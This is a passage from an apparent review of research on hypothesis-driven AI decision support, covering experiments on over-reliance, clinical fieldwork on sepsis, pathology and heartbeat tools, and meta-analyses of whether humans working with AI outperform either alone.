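In a second study, 95 new participants explained their choices. Those shown evidence for all three prices used it more than the other groups used theirs, and several noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house whose actual price was high, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one, and everybody chose medium. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. The evidence weights come from the same model as the prediction. Because the three prices had equal starting probabilities in this experiment, anyone who picked the price with the largest total weight was following the model's hidden prediction.

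A larger experiment found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each stranger, including age, education and part-time work, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The hypothesis-driven group had one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against.

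| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The hypothesis-driven group scored worst, but the differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.154). All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the other two. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence for every stranger. When participants described how they had decided, those with buttons mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with about three for those without help. Perhaps they relied on the software for some of their thinking, which Miller hoped to prevent.

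The task gave his approach little chance to help. There were only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, and participants had no third possibility to explore. The model, which scored 0.178, was only slightly better than unaided people, so even perfect use of it would have gained them little. Each person made four estimates, which made individual scores noisy, and Kornowicz had planned the sample to detect medium-sized differences, not small ones like those Le and colleagues found. He drew the strangers from a pool of 20 people, and the model was right about 15 of them. That is close to the point where neither design has an advantage, according to the rough calculation from the house prices.

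### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two interfaces can lead to equally accurate decisions but different errors. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) look for this difference using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they want before saying yes.

Suppose two analysts each check 100 files that match a suspect and 100 that don't. The first correctly identifies 84 of the matches but also accuses 50 innocent people. The second finds only 50 matches and accuses 16 innocent people. Both make 66 mistakes. If *H* is the share of real matches an analyst accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity and threshold are

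*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Both analysts have a sensitivity of 1. The first has a threshold of −0.5 and the second +0.5, so the second wants more evidence before accusing anyone.

In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. For the AI help, the researchers selected GPT-4 outputs so that 70% were correct. Participants had no AI, a plain recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, or the hypothesis-driven design. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

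Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three kinds of recommendation significantly lowered people's thresholds compared with having no AI. The reduction was 0.19 for the plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploring tool. The result for the exploring tool supports Miller's view that the recommendation itself causes the harm, because letting people explore alternatives did not cancel its effect. The hypothesis-driven design lowered the threshold by only 0.09, which was not significant. It was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

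These comparisons all use the group that had no AI as the baseline, so they give weaker evidence about how the designs differ from each other. The plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven design differ by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The difference between recommendations with explanations and the hypothesis-driven design is more convincing.

"Bias" may also be the wrong word for the shift. The baseline threshold of 1.16 was very cautious. If themes were present in about half the puzzles and both errors were equally bad, the best threshold would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved people toward it. Benk and Miller have forensic work in mind, where caution makes sense because a false accusation is worse than a missed match. In cancer screening, where a miss is usually worse, the same shift could be welcome.

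People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no more stable. Benk and Miller call these participants experts, but they were members of the public, so the result may not hold for professionals with years of experience.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A less drastic remedy is to keep the recommendation but delay it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the advice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with giving no advice and with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

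The three designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The more a design reduced over-reliance, the less people liked and trusted it. So people who have to do the extra work may prefer Bluster, even though nearly everyone at the talk wanted Prudence as a friend. The designs were most helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking. Miller notes that overall performance did not improve significantly.

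Delay may not help people learn, either. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact. The first tested what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

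In an experiment with 251 people, recommendations with explanations improved people's choices at the time, but people learned no more than they did without them. The result was the same in a second experiment, where 268 people chose first and then saw the advice. In a third experiment, the software gave only the explanation, and people had to work out the answer from it. They made better choices and also learned, and the researchers replicated the result with 300 more people.

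This is good evidence that leaving out the answer can make people think about the reasons for it. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiments could not measure over-reliance. The explanations were also facts about food that people could apply directly to the next question. People learn much less from a bar showing that a house's age counts against a high price, and those who saw only such bars in Le's experiment did badly.

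Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) describes a study published in August 2026. Researchers gave members of the public and primary care clinicians several forms of AI help with images of skin disease. Users deferred more to the model if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. Members of the public often followed persuasive explanations that were wrong, while clinicians resisted wrong advice and did best when the model gave only its prediction.

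The clinicians' result is awkward for Miller because the people he most wants to help did best with a recommendation alone. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the advice against it. If so, clinicians were testing hypotheses without special software. However, the study did not measure how clinicians performed with a hypothesis-driven display, which might have helped them more.

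### Displays trained on people's decisions

Designers could also let a computer learn what to show. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models to produce representations that help people make good decisions. A network turns each case into a picture, and a second model predicts what a person who sees it would decide. Training adjusts the pictures so that the predicted decisions become more accurate. The researchers then show the new pictures to people, use their actual decisions to correct the second model, and repeat.

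In one application, the network turned loan applications into cartoon faces, because people read faces quickly. Like an ecological display, the faces let people rely on perception instead of calculation. But the computer keeps whatever patterns lead people to the recorded outcome, and nobody analyses the constraints of the work.

That makes such a display hard to question. If the network learns to draw a friendlier face for applicants who are likely to repay, the face is in effect a recommendation, and the loan officer cannot tell which facts produced it. Training also rewards accurate decisions on cases like the past ones. It does not reward the network for making an unusual applicant look unusual, which the officer would need to see to doubt the picture. This method could suit quick decisions where accuracy on ordinary cases matters most, but it does not give the officer the chance to examine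 evidence that Miller's approach is meant to provide.

### Missing options, one-sided searches and lost accuracy

A tool that waits for the person to suggest an option may never show evidence for the right one. Miller suggests several solutions. The software could list the likely options, as on his skin-lesion screen. It could let the doctor make her own diagnosis and interrupt only if its analysis strongly contradicted hers, as the critiquing program did for blood banks. Or the doctor could mark the findings she thinks are important and see which diagnoses they support.

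All of these bring back part of what he wanted to remove. A doctor may ignore the four diagnoses that the screen does not highlight, and a program that steps in is still making a recommendation, though later. A late recommendation seems better than an early one, given what Zewe reports about order. Ghassemi, Xu and their colleagues propose a similar approach, in which users commit to a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. But no version can suggest a disease that the model doesn't include. If the gynaecologist's patient has a tumour that has spread from the bowel, the display will still divide 100% among cancer of the ovary, a cyst that has bled and a benign solid tumour.

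A person might also look only for evidence that she is right. Kornowicz found little sign of this, as most people who opened one side of the evidence opened the other within seconds. However, the participants had no reason to care about a stranger's income, whereas a doctor who has already told a patient not to worry has a reason to want the evidence to support her. Miller suggests that when someone picks out evidence for her hypothesis, the software should highlight the strongest evidence against it and also point out any other hypothesis that the same evidence supports. A doctor who cites blood flow as a sign of cancer would then see that it fits a benign solid tumour almost as well.

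Sometimes the evidence itself is unreliable, for example because the sonographer measured from a poor angle. A bar chart gives the doctor no way to record that objection. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using computational argumentation, in which a program represents claims that support or attack each other and works out which ones to accept. The doctor could dispute the measurement without disputing the diagnosis, and models built from different sources could produce arguments against each other's evidence. This might expose some deceptive evidence, provided the models did not share a mistake. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been tested with users.

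The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. Where a model is clearly better than people, anything that makes them follow it less will lead to fewer correct decisions. Miller's restriction to high-stakes cases doesn't remove the problem, because a wrong diagnosis matters more when the stakes are high. He can reply that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for an unusual patient, and that doctors may need to keep their own skills in case the model fails. The nutrition experiments give the second reply some support. Both replies depend on the doctor recognising that a case is unusual, but no participant in Le's second study recognised this when the evidence for one house was misleading.

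## Design studies and fieldwork with practitioners

Most participants in the experiments on hypothesis-driven support were members of the public judging house prices or strangers' incomes. A doctor usually has her own hypotheses, can examine the patient, and has other patients waiting. Several research groups have therefore watched professionals use these displays or asked them to help design one.

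These studies are small, but they can reveal problems with a display, while showing that it improves decisions takes far more data. If one user in five misreads a graph, a study of 13 users has about a 95% chance of including somebody who does, and researchers who ask people to think aloud can hear where they go wrong. Interviews can also reveal what information a model lacks and whether anybody has time to look at its output. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in correct decisions, researchers would need about 290 decisions with each display, and they would have to know which decisions were correct. The sepsis studies described here collected at most about 25 decisions per display, and nobody knew which were correct.

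### Alerts that arrive after the diagnosis

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports interviews with five physicians and a nurse from one hospital, all of whom had used the Epic Sepsis Model. They described a cycle of forming hypotheses, ordering tests and revising the hypotheses before deciding whether to treat, test again or wait. The model's score addressed only the final decision, and all six had come to ignore it.

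An emergency physician said that relying on the score would put her department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. Some alerts appeared shortly after a doctor had recorded sepsis and ordered antibiotics. A model trained on doctors' orders could produce such late alerts, as could one that needed laboratory results. Staff still had to respond to each alert. The software included an explanation that gave each factor's contribution as a percentage, but only one of the six knew about it. The same physician estimated that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so few are likely to look for an explanation several clicks away.

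### Choosing the next test

The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype that forecasts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a band around the forecast to show its uncertainty. It also recommends up to five laboratory tests. When a clinician selects one or more, SepsisLab shows how the results might change the forecast and narrow the band.

To measure the uncertainty, the program fills in the missing test results with random plausible values, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the outputs is the uncertainty, *U*. To assess test *i*, the program assumes a result for it, measures the remaining uncertainty, and averages this over 500 assumed results to get *U*ᵢ. It recommends the test with the largest reduction in uncertainty, *U* − *U*ᵢ.

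Suppose a patient has no lactate result and no white blood cell count. The missing lactate result alone would give the forecast a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the missing cell count alone would give it 5. If the two are independent, *U* = √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. A lactate test would reduce the uncertainty to 5 and a cell count would reduce it to 10, so the program would recommend the lactate test.

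This calculation finds the test that would most reduce the uncertainty in the model's forecast, which may not be the test the doctor needs. If the forecast is 60% and she treats anyone above 20%, almost no lactate result would change her decision. A test that identified the bacteria might change her choice of antibiotic, but the program cannot recommend a test that the model doesn't use. As with the tumour models, a forecast with a narrow uncertainty band can still be wrong.

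On past patients' records, the model's AUROC was 0.79 without laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only the 9.6% of results that the program selected, it was 0.89. This is good evidence that the program picks tests that are informative for the model, but the researchers did not measure whether it helps clinicians order better tests.

The same six clinicians tried the SepsisLab prototype for about half an hour each, using ten past patients' records, and all of them liked the test recommendations. Their approval is weak evidence, because the researchers had designed SepsisLab around their complaints and did not compare it with another new display. The clinicians' individual comments are more useful. One warned against showing too much information at once and suggested presenting it in steps. Others wanted to see how treatments might affect the patient's condition, which a risk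 forecast cannot show.

Even so, recommending tests is a promising use of a what-if probe, because it ends with new evidence about the patient.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and, for each, estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives the best chance of survival.

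Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from past records. The researchers had chosen moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. Clinicians received no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the features that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, with the model's rating of each and how often doctors had chosen it.

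About 42% of the clinicians' decisions matched the model's advice, whichever display they used. Without any advice, 33% would have matched. With 24 decisions per display, that is ten matching decisions instead of eight. The researchers also analysed what participants said as they worked and found large differences between people that the averages do not show.

| Response to the advice | Clinicians | What they did |
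|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiated | 12 | Often adopted part of it, or changed the dose or timing |
| Considered it | 3 | Took all of it or none, depending on the case |
| Trusted it | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One clinician who negotiated agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but would give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see whether they worked. Others liked the proposed treatment but not the dose, and one of them compared giving 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

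This behaviour is hard to describe as over-reliance or under-reliance, because those terms cover only following advice or rejecting it. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would also miss most of it, as it would have missed that some Delft participants accepted advice in order to change it.

The feature chart raised people's ratings of how useful the advice was by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but did not make them follow it more often. Patients also seemed harder to treat when the display offered alternatives, by 1.1 points compared with no advice. Because everyone saw the displays in the same order, practice or tiredness may explain some of these differences. The chart showed why the model had put a patient in a certain state, but not why that state called for a certain treatment. One physician could not see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluids over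 vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient. They might raise her legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help, or use an ultrasound scanner. One physician would do this if the AI disagreed with him about how much fluid to give. He would be testing a hypothesis about the case with evidence the model never had. Even advice that is often wrong could be valuable if it prompts doctors to examine the patient when they would otherwise have missed something. The experiment could not test this, because participants had only the records.

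The study also could not show whether the advice helped or harmed. Participants agreed with the treatment that a majority of senior physicians had chosen without advice 50% of the time when they had advice and 63% of the time when they did not. The difference was not significant, and even a larger one would have been hard to interpret. Some participants dismissed recommendations to start vasopressors early, but there is some evidence that early use can help.

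### Small pieces of information that change a plan

Some of the same researchers later studied more closely which parts of a display influence doctors. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, they followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 fellows, qualified doctors in advanced training, to plan treatment for four complicated cases from past records. Each fellow worked on one case without AI and on the others with three of seven interfaces. The simplest interface recommended a treatment. Another listed the patient's most unusual features, and the interactive ones let the doctor select a treatment and see what happened to similar patients who received it.

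Merely mentioning a treatment may have prompted doctors to consider it. One patient, whom the researchers called Richard, was probably retaining too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered starting them and nine did. Of the six fellows without AI, one considered them. If the display had no effect and the same 13 fellows would have considered diuretics anyway, random assignment would put at most one of them in the group without AI about 6% of the time. The evidence for an effect is therefore suggestive. It does not show that diuretics would have helped Richard, whose actual doctors had not given him any at that point.

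A list of unusual features worked differently. It helped by drawing attention to a contradiction in the evidence, which the fellows then resolved themselves. For a patient called Deborah, the list included heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but according to her case summary a recent scan had found no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the list looked for other signs of how well her heart was working and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, although the model's estimates favoured giving none. Her actual doctors had given her more than a litre, but none of the six fellows without AI did. A list of the features that patients shared with similar cases had no visible influence on anybody.

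Even a strange prediction could prompt useful thinking. One interface showed a prediction that a patient with low blood pressure would do best if doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors. A surprised fellow looked for a reason and thought of propofol, a sedative that lowers blood pressure, which gave him a new hypothesis about the patient that a doctor could check. But people can also invent a plausible reason for a bad prediction, and some fellows talked themselves into agreeing with recommendations that had surprised them.

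### The evidence that doctors found most convincing

For difficult cases, the fellows most wanted what one of them called "true data", such as the outcomes of similar patients under different treatments. The interactive displays came closest to providing this. They found 100 similar past patients and showed how often those who had received the selected treatment died or later needed vasopressors. One fellow chose diuretics for Richard because patients who received them had done better.

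This is the same mistake as in the early antibiotics example, because doctors may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering. Another fellow valued the displays because no study had settled the question. The lack of a study is a good reason to want evidence, but it also means the doctor has no trial to correct a misleading comparison.

Finding no difference can also mislead. The displays highlighted only statistically significant differences. Suppose that, among the similar patients, ten of the 50 who received a vasopressor died, as did 15 of the 50 who did not. The death rates are 20% and 30%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the display would not highlight it. One fellow who saw no significant difference between Deborah's options concluded, "It sounds like you could have done anything here." With so few patients,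 the display could easily have missed a very important difference. A range of plausible differences would have been a better guide than a missing highlight.

Several fellows also reconsidered a plan after learning that hardly any other doctors had chosen it for similar patients. Seeing other doctors' choices could help a doctor catch a careless mistake, but it could also discourage one who has correctly noticed that her patient is different. Three senior physicians in the 2023 study worried that showing these choices would steer novices towards mistakes common among less experienced clinicians.

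### Steering an image search and editing a heartbeat

Pathologists and doctors who read heart traces are better able to judge a model because they can examine the same image or trace themselves.

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) worked with pathologists on SMILY, a program that searches past cases for images similar to a tissue sample. The pathologists wanted to see images from other diagnoses as well as the one they suspected. One asked, "What else could this look like?" They also wanted to tell the program which kinds of similarity mattered. SMILY therefore let them crop the image to one region, pick good examples from the results, or move a slider to get more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

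Other pathologists, who did not know which results came from the refined searches, confirmed that the tools worked roughly as intended. The sliders produced images with more of the requested feature in 99% of comparisons. But when one pathologist tried to guess what the fused-glands slider controlled, he also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. So a user who moves that slider and sees more severe cancers cannot be sure the fused glands are the reason.

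Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said SMILY took less effort. They also rated it as more capable, although its tools did not change the underlying network. Their diagnoses were no less accurate with SMILY, but the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction, because it had only 36 assessments per interface and used images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. Some participants used the tools to test the algorithm and distinguish its errors from their own, although nobody had designed the tools for this. This suggests that professionals form hypotheses about a model when they have an easy way to test them.

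*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) presents an interface for testing a model's predictions. Fourteen physicians used it with a model that sorted single heartbeats into four types. The model classified 98.3% of beats correctly, but 89.3% of the beats were normal, and it classified only 70% correctly in each of the two rarest types. The physicians could compare a beat with the most similar ones in the training data, or change its shape and see whether the classification changed.

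With an ordinary chart of important features, the physicians often rationalised the model's mistakes, abandoning their own first reading and searching the trace for something to justify the wrong answer. The similar beats helped them more. When a model is uncertain between two types, the trace is probably ambiguous if the similar beats are hard for a cardiologist to tell apart. If those beats look nothing like each other, the model has probably learned a poor measure of similarity. The physicians also used the editor to check whether the model's behaviour made medical sense.

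These results come from think-aloud sessions, so they do not measure how many more errors the physicians would catch. They fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a physician can see that two heartbeats have different shapes but cannot see from any display whether a patient will develop sepsis tonight.

### A threshold mistaken for a prognosis

Before people can test a model, they have to know what its output means. In *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis*, Staes, Beck and colleagues (2023) spent five rounds designing a display to help oncologists discuss survival with patients who have advanced cancer. Thirteen oncologists commented on static screens.

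The model classifies a patient's chance of surviving six months as "low" or "likely" by comparing its numerical output with a 30% threshold. Early designs displayed both numbers. Some of the project's experts, who included clinicians and technical staff, believed that the output was the patient's chance of survival. The team also found that people had mistaken the 30% threshold for the patient's chance of survival. In a hypothetical case where 80% of patients just above the threshold survive six months, a doctor who thought their chance was 30% would tell most of them to expect the wrong outcome.

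Sliders would probably not have exposed the error. If a user had entered worse test results, the number would have moved in the expected direction, which might have made the misreading more convincing. The team removed both figures and instead showed how many patients with the same type of cancer, stage of treatment and risk category had survived.

The oncologists also noticed gaps in the model's inputs. It counted only treatments given at that cancer centre, so a patient who had already had four treatments elsewhere would appear to be starting the first. Others pointed out that it lacked a standard measure of how well a patient copes with daily life. They could raise these objections because they knew which inputs the model used. The first design had displayed only the 14 most influential of the 45 inputs, and the final one displayed them all.

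Meeting practitioners' requests can also make a model more credible without improving its predictions much. The team added the type of cancer and the sites it had spread to because oncologists expected to see them, although both contributed very little to the predictions. One oncologist wanted to compare survival with and without treatment, as the SepsisLab participants had wanted to explore treatments, but the model could not support that comparison either.

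The team learned little of this from satisfaction ratings, which averaged 5.8 out of 7 in the fourth round and 5.6 in the fifth, even though it had revised the display in between. The useful findings came from asking people what they thought each part of the screen meant.

### What caseworkers know about a family

Missing information is an even greater problem in child welfare, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers at an agency that uses a risk score. The workers drew on details of the family's situation that the model did not capture. They also knew that the score estimated the risk that a child would later enter foster care, while they were often concerned with whether the child was safe now. The agency put pressure on how they used the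 score, so they were not entirely free to disagree with it even when they had good reason to.

Zytek and colleagues (2021) designed a tool called Sibyl with child welfare screeners and evaluated it with 13 experts. Sibyl shows how much each factor contributes to a family's score. A worker can use it to see, for example, that the model has counted an old report, but she has to supply any information the model lacks. She may know that the person who made the report is fighting the father for custody. There is no slider for that fact, and changing the others will not show her how much it should matter.

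### Finding time to ask questions

In the intensive care units that the researchers visited, a team typically reviewed five to ten patients in about two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes per patient. That time must also cover reports from nurses and trainees and a discussion of the plan. If a doctor spent three minutes probing a model for each of ten patients, she would use a quarter of the round. The participants in these studies had no other patients waiting, so their willingness to explore a display is weak evidence of what they would do at work.

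The time available also depends on the decision. When doctors first suspect sepsis, they follow a protocol and start treatment quickly, because a delay may do more harm than an unnecessary antibiotic. Doctors would least welcome an exploratory display at that point. Several days later, they may have to decide which of three treatments to withdraw first, or work out why a patient is not recovering. Guidelines help less with these questions and doctors disagree more, so a few minutes with a good display could be worthwhile. One physician said he wanted something to make him "take a step back and pause".

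Most fellows still wanted to form their own impression first. One would treat a patient as usual and think harder about her unusual heart rate only if she did not improve. This suggests a display should keep such details available without interrupting anyone, and make them prominent when a patient does not respond as expected. Different staff may also need different displays. In the hospital that used the Epic model, nurses received the alerts and decided whether to tell a physician, who then decided what to do. A nurse who only has to decide whether to tell a physician would have little use for a tool for probing the forecast.

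Doctors also have a competing way to test their ideas. When they are unsure whether a patient needs more fluid, they often give a small amount and watch the patient's blood pressure. As one physician put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". This is exploratory action in Flach's sense, like touching the brake on an icy road. It carries some risk for a patient who already has too much fluid, but it tests the patient instead of the model, and a doctor can do it while attending to someone else.

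## Pooled results and how improvement in judgement is measured

The time a doctor spends probing a model should improve her decisions, but researchers have used at least four standards to measure improvement, and a display can meet one and fail the rest. Some researchers compare her decisions with those she makes alone, and others compare them with those the model makes alone. Some test whether she has become better at telling right advice from wrong. Others focus on grave errors, which may become rarer even while she makes more small ones.

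### Four meanings of improvement

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 70. When she sees the model's advice, she corrects 8 of its 20 errors but overturns 12 of its 80 right answers, so together they get 80 + 8 − 12 = 76. The advice has helped her, but the model alone would have got four more cases right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call her improvement "human augmentation". They use "synergy" only when the pair does better than either the human or the model alone, which is also called complementary performance.

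The doctor is not careless. She overturns 40% of the wrong answers and only 15% of the right ones, but there are four times as many right ones. If a model is right with probability *p*, and she overturns a share *a* of its wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones, the pair beats the model only if

*a*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

With this model, she would have to be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is nine, and at 95% it is nineteen. A more accurate model is therefore harder for her to improve on, even if she is as good at spotting errors as before.

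To judge her reliance on the model, we also need the answers she would have given alone.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 20 | 10 |

Assume that she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. Her acceptance of 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations overstates her over-reliance, because she would have made the same mistake alone in ten of those cases and gives up a right answer in only two. Her main failing is stubbornness, because she keeps her own wrong answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the model could have corrected her.

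*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance. About ten counted only over-reliance and under-reliance. Those counts cannot separate following bad advice from happening to agree with it. Another ten used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer after starting with a wrong one (8 of 20 here). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice (8 of 10).

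These measures are more informative, but they require people to answer before seeing the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 studies. Answering first reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment with meals, so the measurement may change the behaviour it is meant to record.

People's confidence can also be well or badly calibrated to their accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI system with a reported accuracy of about 76%. When explanations were added, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose. They did much better with the system than alone, but would have done much better still by copying its answers.

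Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad each error is. Suppose our model's 20 errors are 5 missed cancers and 15 needless referrals, and a missed cancer is nine times as bad. Counting a needless referral as one unit of harm, the model's errors add up to 5 × 9 + 15 = 60. Suppose the doctor corrects four of the missed cancers and four of the needless referrals but makes 12 mistakes of her own. The pair's accuracy is 76%, lower than the model's, whichever kind of mistakes she makes. If all 12 are needless referrals, the pair's total harm is 9 + 23 = 32, about half the model's. If four of them are missed cancers and the rest needless referrals, it is 64, slightly more than the model's.

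### What happens on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23.

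| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Nearly all the machine-learning recommendations discussed so far are for decision tasks.

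The strongest pattern is that results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments in the analysis, people did two tasks with help from an AI system that was 73% accurate on each. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the system they reached 69%, still below the system's own accuracy. When the task used pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

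A rough calculation supports this. If the person's and the system's errors were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. That would have been 15 and 14 points above the better of the two alone, so the possible improvement was about the same in both tasks. People achieved most of it with the birds but none of it with the reviews.

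The averages are a poor guide to how well any particular display works, because 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from sampling error. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, since picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever party was lucky. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that there is no overall effect in either direction when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

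Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract their results. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second estimate is based on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI system by itself, and it falls to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded.

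The new analysis also casts doubt on the most encouraging result of 2024, that when the person was better than the AI, the two together comfortably outperformed either alone. In the newer experiments, pairs beat people working alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. However, the two analyses cover different systems, since the later one excludes simple predictive models like the one for ovarian tumours. The automated extraction may also contain mistakes. A second AI agent from another company agreed with 83% of a sample of decisions about which papers to include after full review, and the researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage.

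In medicine, pooled evidence is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies and could pool diagnostic accuracy from only two. Clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with it did not always outperform it.

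### Explanations, with and without feedback

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to either augmentation or synergy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) looked more closely at explanations across 27 articles. People with advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with the advice alone. Larger gains tended to come from studies with a higher risk of bias, so even this small advantage is doubtful. The type of explanation (important features, a counterfactual or similar examples) had no significant effect.

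The 2026 analysis looks more favourable, because explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). However, this result compares different groups of experiments rather than the same AI system with and without an explanation. The systems with explanations may have been better, or may have been used on easier tasks. The researchers tested many features like this without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

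Explanations may make people less selective about which predictions they follow. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared the same predictions with and without explanations written by a language model. Participants who saw only the predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. The explanations made people follow both kinds more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not improve.

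Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason why explanations often disappoint. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition. Participants in the others could see the explanation for a model's answer but had no way to learn when such explanations were good.

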